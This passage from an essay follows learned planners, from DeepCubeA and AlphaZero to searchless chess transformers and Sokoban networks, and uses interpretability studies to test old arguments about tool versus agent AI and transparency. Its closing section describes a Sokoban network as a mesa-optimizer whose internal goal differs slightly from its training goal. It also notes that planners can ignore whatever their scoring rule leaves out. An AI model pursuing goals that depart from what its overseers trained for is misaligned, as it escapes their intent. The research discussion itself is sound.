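It solved all 1,000 thoroughly scrambled cubes the researchers tested it on. It found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. Another 36.4% of its solutions were two moves too long, and the remaining 3.3% were four moves too long, counting a half turn as two moves. By that measure the hardest positions need 26 moves, not 20, as *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric* explains.

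DeepCubeA still searched heavily, generating 6.6 million positions per cube on average and taking 24 seconds. Rokicki's exact solver, which builds on Korf's approach with more group theory, generated 2 million positions, took 2.2 seconds and always found a shortest solution. But it needed 182 gigabytes of tables, while DeepCubeA's network took up 0.06 gigabytes. On the three known positions that are 26 turns from the solution, DeepCubeA found optimal solutions in about 19 seconds each, compared with nearly four hours for the exact solver.

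DeepCubeA lacks the route finder's guarantee of a shortest solution, which depends on a heuristic that never overestimates the distance left. The researchers checked 100,000 positions and found that the network's estimate was too high for about a third of them, though rarely by more than one turn. So when DeepCubeA returns a 23-turn solution, its user can't know from the program whether 21 turns would have been enough.

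Other researchers have tried to restore the guarantee. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (2025) trains networks to reproduce tables like Korf's. These tables list every case, so researchers can check a network against all of them. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of tables of known distances.

Yudkowsky thought people had needed to understand the cube's deep structure explicitly before they could solve it well. DeepCubeA learned some of that structure without anyone describing it. Its solutions often contained a turn, then a different turn, then the reverse of the first, which moves a few pieces without disturbing others. This pattern made up 13.1% of all three-turn sequences in its solutions, compared with 9.2% in the exact solver's.

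### Beating the best human entries on larger cubes

Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, simplified the training. They scrambled a solved cube and trained a network to predict the number of random turns in the scramble. That number is often higher than the true distance from the solved state, because random turns can partly undo each other, but it is a good enough guide.

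Their program used beam search instead of A*. At each step it examined every position one turn further on, kept a fixed number with the lowest estimates, and discarded the rest. In the best runs it kept almost 17 million positions. The researchers also trained several networks separately and used the shortest solution any of them found.

| Solver, on the same 1,000 cubes | Shortest solutions | Average length in quarter turns |
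|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 100% | 20.64 |
| DeepCubeA | 60.3% | 21.50 |
| Chervov and colleagues, one network | 97.3% | 20.69 |
| Chervov and colleagues, 26 networks | 98.4% | 20.67 |

The larger cubes are a better test of Yudkowsky's claim because there was still room to improve on what people had done. A 4×4×4 cube has about 7 × 10^45 positions and a 5×5×5 has about 10^74, far too many for exact solvers based on tables. In a 2023 competition on the website Kaggle, more than a thousand teams looked for short solutions to a set of puzzles that included both. The learned solver later beat the best entry on every one of these cubes, averaging 46.5 moves against 53.5 on the 4×4×4 and 92.2 against 96.6 on the 5×5×5. A later version of the work, Chervov's *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Rubik's Cubes*, reports that the method can handle puzzles with up to 10^145 positions.

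Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026) sped up the search further in *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*. Their network rates all the possible turns at once, so the program doesn't have to evaluate each neighbouring position separately. With wide beams, it found solutions about as long as those from the method of Chervov and colleagues, but took 1.7 seconds instead of 6.2 on the ordinary cube and 51 seconds instead of 331 on the 4×4×4. It still solved 47% of ordinary cubes when it kept only one position at each step and so did almost no searching.

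None of these learned solvers can guarantee how close its solution for a large cube is to the best one. People are still working on methods that can, such as the one in *Solving Large Rubik's Cubes within a Factor of 2.37+o(1) of Optimal* (2026).

### Who did the research

The last step of Yudkowsky's argument is false if taken literally. Using only a distance estimate and a simple search, without doing any computer science or writing any code, a program found better solutions to the 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes than a thousand teams had.

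Yudkowsky could reply that people did the research for DeepCubeA. He had said that humanity solves the cube by inventing an artifact that thinks in a better way than people do, and DeepCubeA is such an artifact. That is true, but his argument depended on the planner doing the research. If the research can happen before the planner runs, the planner can be quite simple.

He might also say that training is a way of writing code, since nobody chose the millions of numbers in these networks. He would be partly right, because the numbers encode a method of judging positions that no programmer could have written down. But the programmers decided in advance what the numbers could be used for. Whatever the training produces, the network takes in a description of a cube and returns an estimate or a rating of the possible turns. It can't start an experiment or work on another problem.

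The results partly fit Karnofsky's picture, in which people devise a method and fast hardware runs it. Chervov and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of positions kept shortened solutions by roughly the same amount. But their method doesn't copy human prediction, and Yudkowsky was right to doubt that a sped-up human brain would be the way to solve the cube.

### When nobody supplies the rules

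Agostinelli and colleagues say that before their method can tackle a new problem, people must provide a way to describe each position, a rule for what each move does, a goal, and a way to move backwards from the goal.

Even adapting the method to another puzzle can be difficult. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. The researchers therefore couldn't create practice positions by making ordinary moves from the finished puzzle, and had to let the program pull the boxes instead. DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test puzzles, but only after a person noticed the problem and changed the rules used for training.

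Treating a disease is much harder to set up this way. Nobody has an exact rule for what a new drug will do to a patient, and no single state of the body counts as cured. Nor can a program start with a healthy patient and run random treatments in reverse. Because the cube's rules are exact, DeepCubeA could practise 10 billion times without touching a real cube. A medical planner that practised on a faulty model would learn treatments that work in the model but might fail in real patients.

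*Diffusion Models for Cayley Graphs* (2025) points out that machine learning systems increasingly can solve hard problems by exploring, without a full description of the problem. For a cube, exploring means turning the faces and seeing where the pieces go. For a new drug, there may be no records of anyone taking it, so somebody has to run a trial.

At that point Yudkowsky's claim becomes plausible again, in a weaker form. A planner that outdoes people in a field they don't understand will need knowledge that people don't yet have. People could still gather it, with the planner suggesting which experiments to run, as Karnofsky proposed for his tool. But a general planner that can't wait for researchers to prepare each field will have to work out the rules for itself, as some AI systems that do original research have begun to do.

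## AlphaZero: chess learned from the rules alone

In 2011 Karnofsky already believed that a program could teach itself to play chess better than any human. He explained why in an email to Tallinn on 15 May, which they published. If people fully understand the rules of an environment, he argued, they can simulate it, and a specialised program can learn very quickly by trial and error in the simulation. Its programmers would have to know the rules of chess, but they wouldn't need a deep understanding of how to win.

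He found it hard to imagine anyone building an AGI this way. The program would seem to need "a perfect simulation of the entire real world" to practise in. He thought people would first have to work out what general intelligence is, because otherwise they couldn't tell the program which changes to its own code were improvements. Anyone who understood intelligence that well could skip the self-improvement and write the Google Maps AGI directly.

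Tallinn had suggested that it might be easier to start a program that improves itself than to design a very capable one by hand. Karnofsky replied that even if the real world was more like chess than he thought, the history of chess programs was evidence against this, because people had written the winning algorithms themselves and run them on fast hardware.

Six years later, a program learned chess in the way Karnofsky had said was possible in theory.

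### A network that learns from its own search

Google's AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a tree search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) announced it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, and the full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, came out in December 2018.

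The network takes in a chess position and returns a probability for each possible move, which indicates how promising the move looks. It also returns a value between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move (1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss). This value serves the same purpose as Deep Blue's hand-written evaluation function. Before training, the network's internal numbers are random, so both outputs are useless.

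The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, runs many short simulations. Each starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move along the line.

At each step of a simulation, the program has to decide which move to follow. It takes the one with the highest score on this formula:

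Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move. P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number that have tried any move from this position. The constant c sets how much weight the program gives to moves it has hardly explored.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has run 13 simulations from a position, 10 through move A and 3 through move B.

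| Move | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 3.61 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 3.61 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.11 |

A has done better so far, but the next simulation goes through B because the network rates B highly and few simulations have tried it. If B's average stayed at 0.3, B would get nine more simulations before the program went back to A. If B is the better move, its average should rise and the program will keep exploring it.

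When the simulations are finished, the program plays the move it has tried most often, though during training it sometimes picks another so that the games vary. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of many positions, whereas in alpha-beta search one badly misjudged position can decide the result. The 2017 paper suggests that averaging suits a neural network because the network's occasional errors tend to cancel out.

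Because the search looks ahead, it usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search more closely. If the network gives a move a probability of 20%, but 600 of the 800 simulations go through it, training moves that probability closer to 75%. Training also moves the network's value for each position towards the game's actual result. The slightly better network then improves the search in the next games, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

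For each position, the training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − π · log p

Here z is the actual result, v is the value the network predicted, π gives the share of simulations that went through each move, and p gives the network's probability for each move. The full formula also has a penalty for large numbers inside the network. In self-play, the program plays both sides of every game, so it needs no human opponent and no record of human games.

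### Nine hours and 44 million games

AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in about nine hours of chess training. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. Training this quickly was expensive, because DeepMind ran 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips at once.

DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, a free engine that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. At the time, Stockfish worked much as Deep Blue had, with an alpha-beta search and an evaluation function that people had written and tuned. In fast games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training.

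In the 100-game match described in the 2017 paper, played at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 28 games and drew the rest. For the 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues ran a longer match under conditions closer to a tournament's, with three hours per game for each program plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won by a large margin against a newer version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

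AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. These figures show how much better AlphaZero was at choosing which positions to examine. They don't measure total computation, because AlphaZero's network did far more calculation for each position and ran on chips that Stockfish couldn't use.

The programmers gave AlphaZero the complete rules of chess, which it used during its search to work out what position each move would lead to and whether the game was over. They also arranged the network's inputs and outputs to match the board, supplied the approximate number of legal moves in a typical position, and counted very long games as draws. They gave it no piece values or opening book, but during training it discovered the twelve openings that people play most often.

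DeepMind used the same method for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. The training method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network that plays chess can't play Go or plan a journey.

### MuZero and the missing rules

AlphaZero still needed people to write down the rules. DeepMind removed part of this requirement with the program MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*.

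MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, but it doesn't use the rules to find out what a move would do. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second part combines that list with a possible move to produce a new list representing the situation after the move, along with any points gained. A third part takes any of these lists and gives move probabilities and a value. The program can repeat the second step any number of times, so it can look many moves ahead without working out what the board would look like.

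Training adjusts all three parts together so that they predict the right moves, values and points. The lists of numbers only have to contain whatever helps make those predictions, so they don't have to correspond to a chessboard.

This program matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also played 57 old Atari video games, using the picture on the screen as input. A version designed to learn from less experience trained on 200 million frames of each game, about 39 days of continuous play, and its median score was more than seven times that of human testers.

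The learned model worked better for some games than others. In Go, MuZero did as well as a program with the exact rules, even when it searched for 100 times as long as it had during training. In the Atari games, longer searches helped only a little, and the benefit stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought the model might be less accurate for Atari. If so, looking further ahead would rely on worse predictions.

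MuZero weakens Karnofsky's claim that a program would need a perfect simulation to learn by trial and error, since nobody has to write the simulation in advance. But the program still needs somewhere to practise. During training, the real game responded to every move MuZero played and supplied the final result. A computer can easily run a board game or a video game millions of times, but a program learning to plan for floods in a town couldn't get that much practice from real floods.

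### What happened to Stockfish

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design, and trained it on donated computers. In 2019 Leela won the engine championship that Stockfish had won three years earlier.

Stockfish's developers answered with a learned evaluation. They took the design from computer shogi, where Yu Nasu had invented a type of network called NNUE that runs quickly on an ordinary processor. A single move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can reuse most of its earlier calculation instead of starting again. The speed matters because alpha-beta search needs to evaluate millions of positions every second.

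Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, used one of these networks. The developers first trained it on positions that Stockfish had scored by searching, and later on positions from Leela's games as well. They kept the hand-written function for some lopsided positions until they deleted it in 2023.

Stockfish has been the strongest engine for most of the time since that change, with Leela usually its closest rival. Both evaluate positions with neural networks and are far stronger than any human. Engine championships now start many games from unbalanced openings, because two top engines would otherwise draw nearly every time.

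People still write much of Stockfish, however. Its search is still alpha-beta, and over the years developers have added and tested many rules for skipping unpromising moves. The best engine of recent years therefore combines a trained judgement of positions with a search designed mostly by programmers.

With the new evaluation, users could no longer see how much terms such as king safety and pawn structure contributed to the score.

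### How the 2011 arguments look now

Karnofsky's history of chess programs was fair when he wrote it. Some engines had already learned to play, but they were well behind the best. One of them, Meep, had started from random weights, trained by self-play and beaten international masters in 13 of 15 games. But people had chosen which features of the position it should consider, and the strongest engines still used evaluation functions that people had designed. After AlphaZero, chess is a poor example of people working out the right algorithm themselves.

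His reason for expecting AGI to be harder has held up better. He had asked how anyone could tell a program which changes to itself were improvements. Chess provides a test, because its rules determine who won. AlphaZero's programmers didn't have to define a good position, and no definition they wrote would have been as good as the one the network learned. Nobody has a similar test for general intelligence, or for a planner that advises on medicine or tax.

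AlphaZero also partly supports Tallinn's 2011 argument that the easiest way to build a superintelligent program would be to use early versions to develop later ones. Its training does this on a small scale, since each version of the network plays the games that the next version learns from. But training changes only the numbers in the network. The search, the formula for picking moves and the list of possible moves stay as the programmers wrote them. AlphaZero therefore became superhuman without the kind of self-improvement that Tallinn and Karnofsky had been discussing, in which a program rewrites its own code.

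The trained program can still run as a tool. Leela works with the same sort of display program that people used with Rybka, so separability applies to learned engines as well as hand-written ones.

During training, however, AlphaZero had to play its moves, because otherwise its games against itself would have had no results to learn from. In Karnofsky's terms, it spent 44 million games as an agent before anyone could use it as a tool. This was harmless because each action only changed a chessboard in a computer's memory. But a planner that has to learn by trial and error about something nobody can simulate will need to act in the real world first, unless records of what people have done are good enough to learn from. Karnofsky's instructions for tools and agents describe a finished program and leave out how it became able to work out the best action.

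AlphaZero has the same limits that made Rybka safe to consult. It can only make chess moves, and it has no information about people. It doesn't even learn how humans go wrong at chess, because it trains only by playing itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that human players sometimes complicate a drawn position, hoping their opponent will make a mistake, while AlphaZero looks for the best move against a perfect opponent.

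They also noticed that AlphaZero plays without regard to how long a game takes. Human players who are winning often simplify the position to finish quickly and avoid risk. Nothing in AlphaZero's training rewards a quick win, so it sometimes chooses a slow plan instead. This might irritate a spectator, and it is a mild case of what Yudkowsky feared from general planners, whose plans might ignore anything the scoring rule leaves out.

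### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

When Yudkowsky imagined asking Deep Blue "Why?", the main obstacle to a useful answer was the size of the search tree. Learned networks add a second obstacle, because nobody decided what their internal numbers should mean. If people can't find out what a network has learned, Karnofsky's hope that tools would show their reasoning is unlikely to be fulfilled.

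*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) tested whether familiar chess concepts could be predicted from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, and found that many could. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, and nothing in its training encouraged it to play like a person. It had apparently learned some of the same concepts as human players because they are useful for winning.

Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero's network that people didn't already have, then teach them to some of the world's best players. They published the work in a journal two years later as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

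They represented each concept as a list of numbers, v. For a position that produces the numbers z inside the network, the product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. To find v, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with lines that its search had rejected. At every step, v had to satisfy

v · z (preferred line) ≥ v · z (rejected line)

Many lists would pass this test, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring plus and minus signs. This makes most of the entries zero and helps to leave out anything irrelevant. The result is a possible reason for AlphaZero's choice, although at this stage it has no name and nobody knows what it means. (If AlphaZero was trying to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

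Most of these candidates were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, which favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. Then they tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of the network with example positions, and tested that version on new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. Finally, they dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these didn't fit positions from AlphaZero's games consistently better than positions from human games.

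The four grandmasters in the study were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik was a former world champion, and Gukesh won the title the year after the study came out. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then looked at the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main line of calculation, and finally tried a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

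The study gives the results as anonymous percentages, which work out as follows:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concepts. So the players may have learned the concepts, or they may just have got used to AlphaZero's style. The test on the weaker network did include such a comparison, and examples of a concept helped it much more than random positions from AlphaZero's games.

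One of the more successful concepts involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the sensible square. This apparent waste of time provoked a pawn move that weakened the area around Black's king, so White could give up the queen several moves later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the calculation. The same player found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on this concept and two in the next four.

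The players didn't learn another concept, which involved giving up material for space. One grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose another. The researchers suspected habit was part of the reason, since people learn rules such as getting the king to safety early, and AlphaZero follows such rules less strictly.

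These results give some support to Karnofsky. The players learned from lines of moves, the kind of output Rybka already printed, and AlphaZero didn't need to work out what would convince them. Even MuZero's plans are chess moves that a person can play through on a board, whatever its internal numbers mean.

But he had expected a display that would help an ordinary user understand a recommendation, much as a route map does. In this study, the researchers had to search the network for concepts, throw nearly all of them away and pick the best examples. Then some of the strongest players in the world spent a lot of time on each puzzle and still missed more than half of the moves afterwards. They also had to work out the ideas for themselves, since the concepts came without a description in words. (The researchers could partly describe some of them by measuring how they related to known concepts,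 such as space.)

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ideas are much easier to check there than in science or medicine. If a planner's advice about a new drug depended on an equally unfamiliar idea, even the best doctors might have no quick way to tell whether the advice was good.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

By 2016, Karnofsky no longer thought the difference between tools and agents was a strong reason to dismiss the risks of AI. He was now running Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell and had started to fund work on those risks. He summarised the change in a blog post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), and gave more detail in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

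His main reason had more to do with the views of AI experts than with how programs work. In 2012 he had noticed that hardly any of them endorsed the Singularity Institute's concerns. He guessed that they had strong objections they weren't bothering to state, and he thought the tool argument was the most likely one. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and came to believe that most of their colleagues hadn't thought much about the subject.

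The reaction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* changed his mind further. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it got considerable favourable attention, and the criticisms he saw didn't persuade him. He also saw no AI researcher use anything like his distinction between tools and agents, which made him doubt that the distinction mattered at all.

Karnofsky also gave a technical reason, though only in the longer document. He had learned more about deep learning, which uses large neural networks, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its actions. AlphaZero later combined the two. Karnofsky wrote that reinforcement learning might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He also thought that both techniques made it extremely hard to see why a program did what it did. In 2012 he had known that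 either claim might be true, but both had seemed unlikely.

He didn't cite a chess engine or any other game program as evidence. AlphaZero was more than a year away, and the document doesn't mention DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, that March.

AlphaZero turned out to be a good example of his point about transparency. Its training formula rewards the network for predicting results and for agreeing with the search, but not for being understandable. Researchers had to add the explanations afterwards, with a lot of work and modest success.

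AlphaZero is less useful for judging whether agents are easier to build than tools. In chess the question hardly arises, because the same trained program can serve as either and a move is easy to report. The difference would matter more for a program that learned to act through thousands of small steps, such as the movements of a robot's arm, which nobody could usefully read and approve one at a time. In 2016 Karnofsky hadn't given up on tools, but he thought they were more likely to prove infeasible than he had once believed.

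## Chess networks that play without a separate search

In AlphaZero, a tree search written by programmers calls the network hundreds of times before the program picks a move. The programmers can limit the number of calls, print every line of play the search examined, or stop it from exploring a particular move. Some newer chess programs have no search routine. A neural network takes a description of the position, passes it through a fixed series of layers, and outputs a move.

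Chess networks that play without a separate search are commonly built in two ways. A policy network gives every legal move a probability in a single pass, and the program plays the most probable move. A value network scores positions or moves, and a short loop of ordinary code uses it to score each legal move and plays the one with the best score. That loop resembles the first instruction in Karnofsky's definition of a tool, to calculate the action that maximises some parameter P, but it looks only one move ahead. If a good choice depends on what happens five moves later, the network has to account for that within its layers.

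This is a harder test of separability than Rybka or AlphaZero, because the planning no longer has its own block of code.

### Copying Stockfish's judgement

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the best-known attempt in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores, each an estimated chance of winning, and would have taken about 24 years if the calculations had been run one at a time. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the scores. The largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

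The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, a level the researchers described as grandmaster. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because the evidence comes from online blitz games and nobody has tested them at slow time controls. *CHSM8* (2026) later rated the same network at 2505 from games against Stockfish, slightly below a version half its size.

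The network received only the current position, so it couldn't tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. When it was winning easily, several moves got nearly the same top score, and it sometimes switched between different ways of winning without completing any. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million parameters could have forced checkmate in three moves but began a mate in five. The networks also occasionally made tactical mistakes.

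The researchers dealt with the first two problems in the code around the network. If a move would cause a third repetition, the code reset its winning chance to 50%. If the top five moves all scored above 99%, the code ran Stockfish and, if its scores confirmed this, played its top move. So the program that earned the 2895 rating used a search-based engine to finish some games it was already winning.

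Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that shows how much an ordinary search still adds:

| Program | One pass | One evaluation per legal move | 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer | – | 2299 | – |

Networks without search have improved since then. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) adapted the transformer to the geometry of the chessboard. Their policy network scored 2374, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's on the same scale, and used less than 2% as much computation per move. But search helps the better networks too. The full Leela engine, which uses search, gained more than 100 points from the same design and went on to beat Stockfish in several tournaments. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network was rated 1658 on its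 own and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move.

Developers who want the strongest possible engine therefore still have a good reason to keep a search routine they can inspect. But the networks inside those engines may also be looking ahead, and the search routine's records wouldn't show it.

### Looking for look-ahead inside Leela

A network could play well in one pass just by recognising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, or it could work out what will happen after the opponent replies. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates which of these Leela's policy network does.

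Leela's network suits this kind of study because it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each of its 15 layers updates the lists and passes information between squares. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, since these were more likely to need calculation. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves.

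First they altered the network's internal numbers, a method called activation patching:

1. Make a small change to the puzzle, such as removing a piece, that greatly affects Leela's choice but hardly affects the weaker network's.
2. Run Leela on the changed position and save the numbers for one square at one layer.
3. Run Leela on the original position, but replace the numbers for that square and layer with the saved ones.
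4. Measure how far the probability of the correct first move falls.

In the example, the rook will land on h4 on the third move. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's destination at layer 10 had an average effect large enough to lower the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. The network therefore relied on information stored on that square to choose its first move. Excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered, patching the most sensitive other square had a much smaller effect, enough to lower the probability from 50% to about 37%.

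Patching shows that information matters but not what it is. To find that out, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to read a fact from the network's numbers. Theirs gave each square y a score for how likely it was to be the third move's destination:

score of y = (U × h_y) · (V × h_1)

Here h_y is Leela's list of numbers for square y, and h_1 is its list for the first move's destination. U and V are tables of numbers that the researchers adjusted until the right square usually got the highest score. The probe found the correct destination 92% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters found it only 15% of the time, so most of the information must have come from what Leela had learned.

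A probe has the opposite weakness to patching, because it can find information that the network never uses. Together, the results from the two methods are good evidence that Leela represents a future move and that this affects its current choice. The researchers also found a route the information takes. Transformers use numbers called attention weights to control how much information passes from one square to another, and this network computes about 1.5 million of them for each position. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single weight to zero, the one between the destination squares of the third and first moves, lowered the correct move's probability from 50% to 18% or less.

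All this evidence comes from difficult puzzles that Leela solved, so it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. Skill at puzzles is also a poor guide to playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a later Leela network on puzzles alone, it became better at puzzles but about 260 rating points weaker at chess.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh moves too, though the seventh was faint. Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line of play at a time, but Cruz also studied positions where Leela had no strong preference between two good lines. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it was comparing the two. Cruz couldn't say whether this was true planning or very sophisticated pattern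 matching, and it isn't obvious what experiment would settle the question.

### Finding the right move and playing another

Even a correct account of the look-ahead may not predict what the network will play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these "forgotten puzzles", as they called them, led to checkmate.

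The researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as usual. The winning line usually included a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to replace it with something quieter. To test whether a bias towards safety was responsible, they shifted the network's internal numbers so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change fixed 519 and spoiled 129.

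This kind of intervention shows that the bias contributes to the mistakes, but not exactly how the network produces the bias. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a few positions more closely in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated each layer with many simpler parts, only a few of which are active at once, and traced how those parts affected one another. In one position White could give checkmate immediately, but Leela gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They traced the mating move's low probability to the network giving too much weight to defence involving a pawn on g2. An ordinary search would have found the mate by looking one move ahead.

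The forgotten puzzles also complicate Karnofsky's description of a tool. Leela's network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. In those cases, the chosen move didn't maximise the network's own estimate, and no line in the program required it to. Programmers can still isolate the step that picks a move, but they can no longer assume that it calculates what they would have written down as P.

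### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Researchers have got further with smaller networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box onto a target. These networks learn by trial and error, without a search routine or a separate model of the rules.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that such a network plans: it must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to predict, from the network's activations for each square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network built the routes from both ends at once and replaced some that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could steer the network into following a different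 route by writing that route into its activations.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could read the network's box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the network sometimes walks in a circle before making a push it can't undo, and that its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The network runs its three layers only three times before each step, but it keeps its internal numbers from one step to the next, so it can continue a calculation by taking extra steps. Training had rewarded it for solving puzzles, and circling gave it more time to work them out.

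The researchers could give the network extra time without the walking by showing it the same picture repeatedly and ignoring the moves it chose. Six repetitions at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give the most complete account of such a network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They examined the network's memory by hand and found 59 channels, or grids of numbers, that directly store the planned routes. Erasing what these had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. They also identified the parameters that extend a route square by square. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases part of it so that another can replace it. By strengthening the relevant parameters, they got a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 one.

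That is close to reading a search routine's code. However, the network has only 1.29 million parameters, about one-eightieth as many as the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, and it lays out its plans on a grid like the puzzle's. Even so, the researchers couldn't label 21 of the channels.

The two studies also show that failing to find planning in a network proves little about whether it plans. In 2024, the team looked for signs that the network compared plans by their value, found none, and tentatively concluded that it probably didn't search. The later study found that routes competed and that the one with the stronger signal usually won. It interpreted these signals as something like a learned value.

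The paper therefore calls the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through internal planning. That goal differed slightly from the training goal, because training penalised every step but the network's internal values did not depend on a route's length. The network still tended to take shorter routes, because those usually connected first. In 2012 people were worrying that a planner might contain a second optimiser with its own aims. This network is a real but harmless example that nobody set out to build.

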